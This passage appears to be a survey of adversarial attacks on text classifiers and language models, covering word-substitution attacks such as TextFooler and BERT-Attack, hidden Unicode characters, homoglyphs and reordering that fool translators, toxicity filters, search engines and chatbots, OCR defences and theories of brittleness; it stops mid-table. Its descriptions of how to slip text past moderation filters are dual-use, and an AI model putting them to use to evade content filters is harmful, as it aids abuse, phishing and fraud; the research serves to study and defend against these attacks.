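TextFooler ranks words by how much the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls when each word is deleted. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "a charming and funny film" is positive, which is the correct label. Its confidence falls to 85% without "funny" and to 60% without "charming". "Funny" therefore has an importance score of 0.10 and "charming" a score of 0.35, so the attack starts with "charming". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word up the ranking.

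For each word in turn, TextFooler collects up to 50 neighbours from embeddings designed to put synonyms close together. It discards any that are a different part of speech and tries the others in the text. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the old and new texts into vectors, and the attack keeps a candidate only if the two vectors are similar enough. If any remaining candidates change the label, TextFooler uses the one among them that keeps the text most similar, then stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

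The sentence comparison removes some poor replacements. In a remark about computer-animated faces, the attack changed "expressive" to "diction" without the comparison and to "affective" with it. "Affective" keeps the part of speech but still isn't what the reviewer meant.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used a language model, BERT, to propose the replacements. BERT learned by guessing hidden words in text, so it can suggest words that suit a particular sentence. If the attack hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might suggest "dog", which fits equally well but changes the meaning. The attack therefore leaves the original word visible and takes the words that BERT ranks highest at that position. BERT doesn't distinguish synonyms from opposites, so Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove opposites when they attacked review classifiers.

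Both teams attacked classifiers built on BERT itself, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives the results as Li and colleagues report them.

| Texts | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | Words changed | After BERT-Attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.6% | 6.6% | 12.8% | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| News, by topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 10.6% | 15.4% |
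| News, real or fake | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 15.5% | 1.1% |

(Jin and colleagues' own table has slightly different Yelp figures, with 97.0% accuracy before the attack and 13.9% of words changed.)

BERT-Attack changed nine or ten words in an average IMDB review, which has about 215. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which average 20 words, TextFooler changed about three and reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. Xu (2024) and four co-authors report that a significant portion of the adversarial examples from existing methods change only one word.

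Most of the drop in accuracy comes from choosing which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words in the Rotten Tomatoes reviews but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3%. That is still a loss of almost 18 points, so BERT was sensitive to replacements even when the words weren't chosen to exploit its weaknesses.

The fake-news figures combine two kinds of attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. Someone spreading false stories needs the second kind, so the average accuracy after the attack understates how useful the classifier was against such a person.

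### Large language models as classifiers

A newer alternative to these BERT classifiers is to give a large language model the text with instructions and perhaps a few worked examples. In 2025, researchers adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian and lowered the accuracy of three smaller models by up to 40 points. When they gave GPT-4o the same altered texts and a few examples of the task, its accuracy fell by 6.9 to 15.0 points.

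This was a test of transfer, since the attacks had chosen the replacements to fool the smaller models. Word substitutions had not transferred well between the older classifiers. In Jin and colleagues' tests, film reviews that fooled one model led another to the wrong answer only about 10% to 25% of the time, and that includes mistakes the second model might have made anyway. An attacker who could query GPT-4o while choosing the words would probably do more damage than the Ukrainian test suggests, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may resist better. Some of GPT-4o's changed answers may not have been mistakes, if the replacements had changed what the texts said.

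### Whether readers agree that the meaning is the same

Whether a word substitution is a fair test of a model depends on what the model is meant to predict. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a decent film", a reader sorting reviews into positive and negative would give both versions the same label. But "decent" is a weaker recommendation, so a model that predicts star ratings ought to lower its score.

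The problem is more serious in textual entailment, where a model classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues point out that if a kid in a red hat is running, it follows that a kid is running, but not that a girl is. Changing "kid" to "girl" probably wouldn't change the sentiment of a film review, but here it changes the correct answer. Li and colleagues list changing "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" as a successful attack. BERT classified the first sentence as contradicting "All of the rooms have balconies", but not the second. Readers who take "some" to mean "only some" may well read "many" as a different claim, so BERT's new answer is at least defensible.

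Both teams asked people to check their examples. Two judges looked at 100 of TextFooler's altered Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and their labels for the altered and original versions agreed 92% of the time. They also rated each pair as similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. Li and colleagues had three people label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. The labelers' accuracy was 91% on the original IMDB reviews and 85% on the altered ones. On MNLI, an entailment dataset, it fell from 90% to 70%, so the changes led people as well as BERT away from the original answers.

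Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argued in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that judges should be asked whether the changes preserve a text's meaning, rather than whether the two texts are similar. People may call two long sentences similar because only one word differs, even if that word reverses the point. The researchers had judges rate their agreement that the meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4 for a valid example. TextFooler scored 3.28. An earlier attack, which used a genetic algorithm to choose synonyms, scored 2.70, although the paper that introduced it, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), had reported a human study in which people rated the altered texts as similar to the originals.

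TextFooler's substitutions sometimes change the meaning of a sentence or make it sound unnatural. It changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Most readers would probably agree with the new label, as far as they could make sense of the sentence. This counted as a successful attack even though the correct label had changed too. In another review, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction". A reader can work out what that means but would find the wording odd.

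A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" in place of "a grating, emaciated flick". Judges shown a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

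### How far success falls under stricter limits

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but set stricter limits on its substitutions. They used human ratings to set much higher minimum similarity scores for the swapped words and for the whole text, and they rejected any replacement that introduced an error the grammar checker could find. The success rates below are shares of the texts that BERT classified correctly before the attack. SNLI, like MNLI, is an entailment dataset.

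| Texts | Meaning kept, TextFooler (1–5) | Meaning kept, strict limits (1–5) | Success, TextFooler | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | n/a | n/a | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | n/a | n/a | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the original success therefore depended on replacements that the stricter limits reject. The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it returned the success rate to between 53% and 87%, depending on the dataset, while removing the grammar check raised it by less than two points.

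The search method helps explain why attacks select so many bad replacements. It goes through a long list of candidates and keeps those that change the classifier's answer, and a word that changes the text's actual sentiment is especially likely to do that. The similarity score should exclude such words, but it comes from another model that also makes mistakes, and an attack that tries hundreds of candidates tends to find them. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the similarity checks directly.

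The choice of limits also explains why TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded slightly more often (95.0% versus 91.1% under the loose limits, and 12.0% versus 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries. A new attack may therefore have a higher success rate only because its limits are looser.

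A high similarity threshold also throws out good synonyms, and neither attack rephrases whole sentences, so the low success rates under strict limits don't show that BERT would have withstood 85% to 95% of all fair attempts. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would do against paraphrases that keep the meaning. BERT's remaining failures aren't trivial either. One review advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT call it positive.

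### A larger test with readers

Most of the earlier checks involved very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 reviews, some original and some altered by nine word-substitution attacks. Readers gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks the figure was 55.4%, not much better than guessing.

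The averages combine attacks with very different results. Readers correctly labelled 71.1% of BERT-Attack's texts and 85.9% of TextFooler's, and the TextFooler figure was not significantly lower than for the originals. But when readers saw TextFooler's texts next to the originals, they rated how well the meaning was preserved at only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4. This is the "good" and "decent" problem on a larger scale. The texts keep their label but lose much of their meaning, so a test that checks only the label would pass most of them.

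Readers also thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but 25.5% of those they found very clear. Bad grammar didn't make them more suspicious, perhaps because people often make grammatical mistakes in their own reviews.

Readers outside a study would probably notice altered text less often. The questionnaire began by describing computer-altered text and asked about it after every review, so participants were looking for it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose examples that evenly covered small and large changes, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of changed words. An attack that usually changes 5% of a text would therefore raise less suspicion in practice than in this survey. The share of correct labels did not depend on the amount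 of change, so the finding that many texts had lost their original label is harder to attribute to the survey's design.

*Elephant in the Room* (2020) had already reached a similar conclusion using both human judgments and automatic measures. Most of the attacks it evaluated fooled their classifiers, but their language was often unnatural, and they did not properly preserve the original label.

### Whether a change has to go unnoticed

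The usual standard in this research, that a viewer can't see the change, comes from attacks on images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) holds that practical attacks on text should be unnoticeable and keep the grammar and meaning correct. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) likewise calls imperceptibility necessary. It adds that having people judge this is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures instead.

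Dyrmishi and colleagues defend a version of this standard on practical grounds. They want an attack to count as successful only if readers find the text both valid and natural, because fake news, phishing and hate speech have to get past a filter and then work on a person. If the altered text no longer reads as hateful, or a phishing email is awkward enough to make the recipient suspicious, the attacker gains little by fooling the filter.

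Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that researchers have mixed up several uses of adversarial texts. These texts can help to evaluate a model, explain its behaviour, provide training data or reveal a security risk, and these uses need different rules. They argue that security research should start from what real attackers want and test on tasks they care about. For this, they released Advbench, a collection of datasets, and a simple attack based on rules of thumb that imitates real methods. In their experiments, the attack had higher practical value than the methods it was meant to improve on.

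*Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) collected more than 600,000 altered spellings from text that people had written. Many such changes are easy to see, like the spaces and doubled letters in the comments sent to Perspective. Someone who posts an insult needs the target to understand it, but may not care if the spelling looks strange. Morris and colleagues describe a case in which readers are even on the attacker's side. People who download a pirated PDF may know that the uploader altered it to get past a filter, but they don't mind as long as they can read it.

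How natural an altered text must look depends on who reads it and why, which explains much of the disagreement. An abusive comment can hurt its target even if the wording is odd, but a phishing email has to look as if a bank wrote it, and a plagiarised essay has to get past a teacher as well as the plagiarism checker. Dyrmishi and colleagues themselves write that the right criteria depend on the use and the attacker, and that an attack on a system with no human readers may not need human checks.

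A real spammer can also change the meaning of a message, which the standard experiment forbids. If a filter catches "cheap watches", the spammer can switch to "affordable watches" or to a completely new advertisement that sells as many. Researchers need to preserve the meaning so that they can reuse the original label instead of asking people to judge every altered text. If the meaning changes, they no longer know whether the classifier was wrong, so experiments that measure a classifier's mistakes need strict checks of meaning.

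Researchers have adopted the security tasks but kept the older measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses four of Advbench's tasks: disinformation, toxicity, spam, and sensitive information. It still measures the quality of its altered texts with an automatic similarity score, a language model's estimate of fluency, and the number of added grammatical errors. The similarity score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, the same model whose scores allowed "motorbike" to replace "ride".

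## Text that looks the same but is stored differently

Replacing a word can change what a text says. An attacker can avoid this risk by changing only the character codes that store the text, so that it looks the same when displayed.

Nearly all modern software stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, counts 143,859 characters from 154 scripts, as well as emoji and control characters, which are instructions about how to display the text. To display a line, a program looks up each code point, carries out any instructions and draws the shapes from the font. A language model works from the code points rather than the shapes that readers see.

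Characters with different code points can look alike, as the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а do in most fonts. When Boucher entered "paypal" in Google Translate, the Russian translation was "PayPal". With the Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a, the translation was "папа" ("father").

Write v(x) for the picture that a string x produces on screen. The attacker looks for another string x′ such that

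v(x′) = v(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The altered text x′ looks identical to the original x, even if the attacker adds hundreds of hidden characters. One of Boucher's examples displays only "123" but contains 100 characters. In an image, by contrast, noise becomes visible once the attacker adds enough of it.

Criminals used such tricks before researchers studied them. In July 2000, scammers collected PayPal passwords through a web address with a capital I in place of the final l. In late 2018, the security firm Avanan found phishing emails that got malicious links past Microsoft's filters by putting invisible characters in the addresses. Pajola and Conti (2021) recount the Avanan case in *Fall of Giants* and then study invisible characters as an attack on machine learning.

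### Four ways to change the codes

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2022) used four kinds of change. The table shows a simple example of each.

| Kind of change | Displayed text | Stored characters, in order |
|---|---|---|
| None | doctor | d, o, c, t, o, r |
| Invisible character | doctor | d, o, c, (invisible), t, o, r |
| Homoglyph | doctor | d, (Cyrillic o), c, t, o, r |
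| Reordering | doctor | (start right-to-left), r, o, t, c, o, d, (end) |
| Deletion | doctor | d, o, c, x, (backspace), t, o, r |

An invisible character has a code but displays nothing. If it isn't in a model's vocabulary, the model receives a generic "unknown" token in its place. In the middle of a word, it can also make the tokeniser split the word into pieces, as a misspelling does. A homoglyph looks like another character but has a different code, so it makes the word unfamiliar. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same kinds of change against systems that check claims against written evidence. The attack often altered names and main verbs, which matter most to whether a sentence supports a claim.

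Reordering controls exist for text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts, such as an Arabic or Hebrew sentence that quotes an English phrase. An attacker can use them to store characters in one order and display them in another. In an example from Boucher, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321. A translation model turned this into an equally sensible French sentence with the account number 4321.

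Deletion characters such as backspace date from the days of teletypes and punched tape. They are harder to use in an attack because most systems don't copy the deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to send the characters directly to the model. They also leave visible traces in most web browsers.

Whether two characters look the same depends partly on the font, so Boucher also counts a change as imperceptible if an average reader wouldn't notice it in common fonts.

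### The effect of a few hidden changes

The attacker needs only the model's outputs. The search starts with a set of random hidden changes to the text and runs the model on each version. It then combines features of different versions, keeps a new version if it does more damage than the old one, and repeats. For translation, damage means how far the output is from the original translation. A targeted attack looks for an output as close as possible to the one the attacker wants. When Boucher made examples by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to work, particularly against classifiers, so the search is often hardly necessary.

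The researchers tested five open-source models and three commercial services. The open models translated English into French, detected toxic comments, judged textual entailment, picked out names, and classified emotions. The commercial services were Google Translate, Microsoft's translation service and Perspective. All eight were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change.

Boucher and colleagues report that a single change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable models, and that three changes left most of them "functionally broken". These statements summarize results that differ between tasks, so no single percentage describes the effect of one or three changes. Accuracy on textual entailment, for example, fell significantly after just one change.

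The number of characters in "one change" also depends on the kind of change. An invisible character or a homoglyph takes one character, a deletion two and a reordering ten. Three reorderings therefore add thirty hidden characters, which makes it hard to compare the four kinds fairly.

In Boucher's targeted attacks with five changes, the most effective kind of change produced the chosen label in 80.0% of attempts on textual entailment, 90.2% on names and 79.2% on emotions. The entailment figure includes attempts to produce the correct label, because the researchers targeted each of the three possible labels in turn. About a third of attempts would therefore have succeeded without any change. If all of those still succeeded, the attack produced a chosen wrong label in about 70% of the other attempts. The criterion for names was also loose, because a single token with the chosen label counted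 as a success.

The attack still succeeded in 79.6% of attempts when the entailment model returned only a label, so hiding the model's confidence scores would have given little protection.

Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's toxicity classifier or on the models for names and emotions. Boucher suggests that their tokenisers discarded these characters or that the models had learned from their training data to handle them. The other three kinds of change reduced the toxicity classifier's performance by up to 75%. In one example, its score for "You are a coward and a fool" fell from 96.8% to 8.2%.

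Texts altered to disrupt one translation service also disrupted the other, although that test used only twenty sentences. This matters for content moderation because a platform may translate a post before checking it. Boucher imagines a government inciting violence in a language the platform's moderators can't read. Hidden characters could disrupt both the translation and the toxicity detector.

These models date from 2021 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe current models. Invisible characters did no harm on average in the Chinese tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, but those tests didn't search for the changes that would do the most damage.

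### Pages that a search doesn't find

A search engine compares the words in a query with the words in its index. If two words look identical but have different character codes, the engine may not match them. Boucher found that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. That was before the researchers reported the problem to Google.

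*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fraudster might use this. Someone promoting an unproven drug sets up several websites that praise it, with the same hidden change in every mention of the drug's name, then posts the altered name on social media. People who copy the name into a search engine find the fraudulent sites, because no others contain that string. People who type the name unknowingly leave out the hidden change.

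The attack depends on an ordinary query failing to find the altered page (hiding) and an altered query finding it (surfacing). The researchers measured these two effects separately. They made altered copies of 100 articles from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in easier English, and asked Google and Bing to index them. For Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that they ran themselves, they used the whole encyclopedia. The percentages below are for pages that each engine had indexed. A page counted as found if it was on the first page of results.

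| Change | Google, hidden | Google, surfaced | Bing, hidden | Bing, surfaced | Elasticsearch, hidden | Elasticsearch, surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% | 2% | 98% | 1% | 98% |
| Homoglyphs | 100% | 97% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Reordering | 100% | 98% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Invisible characters (three types) | 1–100% | 34–45% | 100% | 73–93% | 100% | 0–99% |
| Deletion (two types) | 96–100% | 18–20% | 60–71% | 40–57% | 100% | 99% |

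Homoglyphs and reordering worked well for both purposes on Google. Google handled two of the three invisible characters correctly, so ordinary queries nearly always found pages containing them. This is probably also why a normal query found the normal page only 39% of the time. The researchers suspect that Google treated the normal page and these two altered versions as duplicates and picked one at random.

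Bing's figures are less certain because Bing indexed fewer of the pages. The queries also covered only the researchers' own sites, so the test shows which strings an engine matches but not whether an altered page could outrank others on the open web.

In a separate test on the open web, the researchers put hidden changes in random places in 100 ordinary questions and measured how many of the usual search results disappeared. With nine reorderings, Google lost 99% of them and Bing lost 98%. Three reorderings removed about 90% of Google's results. The new results weren't necessarily fraudulent, but someone who pastes a question from a web page might not realise why the answers are so poor.

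The same weakness affected tools that compare or summarise documents. Boucher and colleagues altered 50 quotations as heavily as possible, and Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed all of them with every kind of change they tried. They also gave altered article titles to the 2023 Bing and Google chatbots. Homoglyphs and reordering caused the chatbots to replace 93% to 100% of the web sources they cited.

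### Reading the text back from the screen

One remedy is to draw the text as an image and use OCR to turn the image back into a string. The model then receives the OCR output rather than the original codes, so its answer is

f(OCR(v(x))).

If x and x′ produce exactly the same image, and the OCR program always reads the same image in the same way, the model gets the same string for both and must give the same answer. Many homoglyphs are an exception because they look only nearly the same, so the OCR program may read them differently.

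Boucher and colleagues tested OCR as a defence on the English–French translation model, using the 500 altered sentences already made for each kind of change. They drew the text as an image and read it with Tesseract, an OCR program they had trained further on the font they used. This stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It can also protect an existing model without retraining it.

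But OCR sometimes misreads ordinary text, which lowered the BLEU score of translations from unaltered sentences by 6.2%. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference version. Platforms that receive millions of messages would also have to pay for rendering each one as an image and running OCR on it.

The attack had a disadvantage in this test because the researchers had chosen the hidden changes to mislead a translation model that didn't use OCR. An attacker who knows about the OCR step can look for text that the OCR program will misread.

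### Accents that mislead the OCR program

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues tried this in *When Vision Fails* (2023), two years after the first paper. Unicode has marks that add an accent to any letter they follow. Adding a few of them to a sentence slightly changes its image when displayed, much like the altered pixels in attacks on page images. The attacker can't choose exactly which pixels change, but can send the result as ordinary text.

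The researchers chose the marks with a similar search, but this time they ran the complete system on each version. They added up to five marks per text. The OCR program was TrOCR, which Beerens and Higham attacked with altered images. The table also includes a translation model that reads images of text directly and a question-answering model that works on individual character codes.

| System | Measure | Unaltered text | With accents |
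|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then English–French translation | Similarity to a reference (0–100) | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR, then toxicity classifier | Correct answers | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| German–English translation from images | Similarity to a reference (0–100) | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Question answering from character codes | F1 (0–100) | 67.6 | 5.0 |

With only two marks per text, the toxicity classifier's accuracy fell below 50%, the level of random guessing. It missed insults and labelled a harmless note about a picture of the day as toxic. TrOCR misread the accents instead of ignoring them, so the classifier often received the wrong letters.

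Boucher and colleagues compared these results with unaltered text, not with text that had accents in random places. The experiment therefore shows that accents can defeat the remedy, but not how much of the damage depends on choosing them carefully. An OCR program that struggles with any unusual accent would also make mistakes on text that contains such accents but that nobody has tampered with.

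People had little trouble reading the altered text. The researchers asked 194 people to retype short sentences without the accents, and 93.3% to 97.9% of them got each sentence right. Retyping reveals mistakes such as "tube" for "tub", which the readability ratings in the watermark study could have missed. The participants also judged whether twelve altered sentences were toxic. For each of the six that the classifier got wrong, 93.8% to 99.0% of participants answered correctly. The researchers had picked these sentences by hand and kept them short, so longer texts might be harder to read.

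The two papers together suggest that a second program can correct the first one's misreadings only where it doesn't have weaknesses of its own. OCR resolved the mismatch between the stored codes and the picture, but a program can still read the picture differently from a person. Attackers can also test the two programs together and search for text that gets past both.

Comparing the stored string with the OCR output may be more useful than replacing one with the other. If they disagree, software could send the text to a person instead of trusting either version. Hidden characters and misread accents would both cause a disagreement, but so would ordinary OCR mistakes. An attacker might also still find text that the classifier gets wrong even though the two versions match.

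### What software can safely remove

Hidden characters and homoglyphs change how text is encoded but leave its appearance the same or nearly the same. Software can therefore normalise the text by converting all the variants to one standard string before the model receives it. For instance, removing the accent marks before drawing the text completely stops the attack in *When Vision Fails*.

Removing these marks from every text would change the meaning of some words, though. In German, "schon" means "already" and "schön" means "beautiful". Unicode can store "ö" either as a single character or as an "o" followed by a mark, so a filter that deletes only the marks would turn one version of "schön" into "schon" and leave the other unchanged. Boucher and colleagues recommend removing the marks only where the task doesn't need them, and otherwise training the model on altered examples. They warn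 that this training may teach the model to recognise characters too distorted for people to read.

Invisible characters also have ordinary uses. Persian, which uses the Arabic script, needs one to keep certain letters within a word from joining. In Hindi and other languages with Indic scripts, similar characters control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a combined shape. Many emoji also depend on them. The emoji for a woman who works with computers is a woman and a laptop with an invisible joiner between them, and without the joiner it appears as two separate pictures.

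Direction controls help to display Arabic and Hebrew correctly next to English words and numbers, so a filter that rejected every message containing one would mostly block ordinary messages. Boucher instead proposes following the controls to rearrange the stored characters into the order people see, so that the model receives 1234 when the screen shows 1234.

Homoglyphs also require some judgment, because people who speak several languages often mix Latin and Cyrillic words in one sentence. They rarely mix the two alphabets within a word, so software can treat a mixed word as suspicious without flagging bilingual sentences. Deleting such words would give attackers a new way to remove parts of a text, so Boucher suggests stopping and raising an alarm where possible. For search engines, Boucher and colleagues suggest a warning in the search box so people can retype the query.

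Normalisation can't deal with differences of layout, where every character has its usual code but the arrangement on the page carries part of the meaning. For example, the meaning of a number on an invoice can depend on the label beside it. The digits contain nothing unusual for software to convert, and a model that receives only a string may lose the information about where they were on the page. Yang and colleagues say this kind of loss is why moderation systems missed nearly all of the embedded messages that most people recognised.

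## Why small changes have large effects

A model is brittle if it has high accuracy on ordinary test data but fails under changes that people don't notice or don't think matter. Many of the systems in the earlier sections are brittle. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, answered most questions about clean pages correctly, but an adversarial watermark that left the text readable made almost all of those answers wrong.

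People read the clean page and the altered page the same way, but the model doesn't, so its accuracy seems to rest partly on cues that people don't use. Goodfellow and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2014. They wrote that even classifiers with excellent test results had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, which looks real only from the usual viewpoint.

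### Whether the conclusion follows

The assumption that people read the original and altered text the same way holds better for some attacks than for others. Volunteers had few problems with watermarked pages or accented sentences, but many word substitutions changed the meaning, and in those cases the classifier's new label may be right.

The other premise is that the model fails because of the particular change, not because any change of that size would confuse it. The random-noise control in the WASP study supports this premise for watermarks.

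Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A network could tell a 7 from a 1 by the bar at the top, as a reader does, but misread digits when certain faint patterns are added that never occur on real pages. An attacker who found such a pattern could make the network fail, even though its accuracy on real pages depends entirely on the bar. So a model may be brittle because it relies on cues that people ignore, or because it has faults that ordinary test data don't reveal. Further experiments are needed to tell these causes apart.

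A different objection is that the worst cases an attacker can find are a poor measure of a model's average reliability. Suppose that flipping any one of three particular pixels in a 10,000-pixel image would cause a misreading. A speck of dust on a random pixel would then cause an error 0.03% of the time, while an attacker who knew the three pixels would succeed every time. An archive that scans its own letters should care mostly about the rate of random errors, but an insurer that accepts files from strangers has to consider deliberate attacks.

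This objection correctly describes what an attack success rate measures. But a cue that an attacker can exploit may also fail without an attack when the data change. The hate speech detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt, for example, did much worse on each other's test sets than on their own. High average accuracy on one test set therefore doesn't guarantee high average accuracy on another.

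### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial inputs with a calculation that works even for a very simple model. A linear model multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results to get a score. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, lightening it if its weight is positive and darkening it if its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction, and the total shift is

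ε · m · n

where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of pixels.

Suppose a model scores how much an image looks like a 7 rather than a 1. The image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and every weight in the model is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each pixel's brightness by 8/255, or about 0.03, which is hard to see. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but all 10,000 together can shift it by about 3.1.

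If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel out. The typical total grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is about 100 × 0.0003, or 0.03. Suppose the clean image shows a 1 and has a score of −1.5, which the usual formula converts to an 18% probability of a 7. Random changes typically move that probability by less than a percentage point, while the aligned ones raise it to 84%.

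The aligned shift here is 100 times as large as the random one, and on a page of a million pixels it would be 1,000 times as large. A change that is tiny at every pixel can therefore have a large effect on the output, while random noise of the same strength usually doesn't.

For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes a single change

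η = ε · sign(gradient)

to the whole image. They also tested the idea on a truly linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. Such a change is visible, but people can still read the digits. The result shows that a model doesn't have to be deep or complicated to be brittle.

Training with random noise gave almost no protection. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, and two networks trained on noisy images misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise almost never lines up with the gradient, so the noisy images included almost no changes of the kind the attack makes.

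The linear account fits some attacks on text recognisers well. Converting Song and Shmatikov's altered images to black and white defeated the attack because it removed the small changes before they could add up. But Balkanski and colleagues made Tesseract misread about half of their test words by flipping one pixel, which in the invented model would shift the score by only 0.01. To fail this way, a recogniser must respond much more strongly to particular pixels than the invented model does.

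*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the account more directly. Many networks are linear in pieces, like a curve made of short straight lines, and the account in its strict form assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. The paper concludes that this assumption is false, because it found that the two images lie on different pieces and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction.

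That seems right for the strict form. A weaker form can still be true, because the gradient at the starting point may be a good guide even if the slope changes along the way. The one-step method often works, which suggests that the gradient is a good guide. Attacks that recalculate the gradient hundreds of times, like the one on Tesseract, don't need the slope to stay constant.

### Predictive cues that break easily

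The linear account explains how small changes add up, but it doesn't explain why a trained network gives weight to patterns that people can't see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many of these patterns do predict the label. Training rewards accuracy, so the network uses any pattern that helps, whether or not a person would recognise it.

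"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each image.

Suppose the length of the top bar and a faint grain in the ink both help to tell 7s from 1s, and each has an average score of 0.6, where a positive score points to the correct digit. If the allowed changes to an image can lower the bar's score by at most 0.1, the bar is still useful at 0.5. If they can lower the grain's score by 1.0, it falls to −0.4 and the grain points to the wrong digit. Ordinary training doesn't favor the bar, because both features predict the label equally well on clean images.

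Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks use such fragile features. They slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so that a network put it in a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

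| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Accuracy on a version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed new label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only exploited faults in the first network, the second should have learned nothing about real photographs from them. In the last row, every dog had the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible shapes would have given real dogs that label and scored close to zero.

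The same idea could explain why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks learn similar fragile features from similar data, an image that changes those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

### Objections to the experiment

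The altered images might also have contained faint traces of features that people do use. Altering a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat may add a little real cat shape. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this can happen but reply that the version with fixed labels controls for it, because the visible shapes in that version point strongly to the wrong answer.

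In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised a more serious problem by making adversarial images that contain no useful features. His attack pushes the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten other networks, trained separately for the same task, correct. It therefore avoids patterns that the networks share. He compared it with an ordinary attack under the same limit on pixel changes.

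| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on real photographs after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
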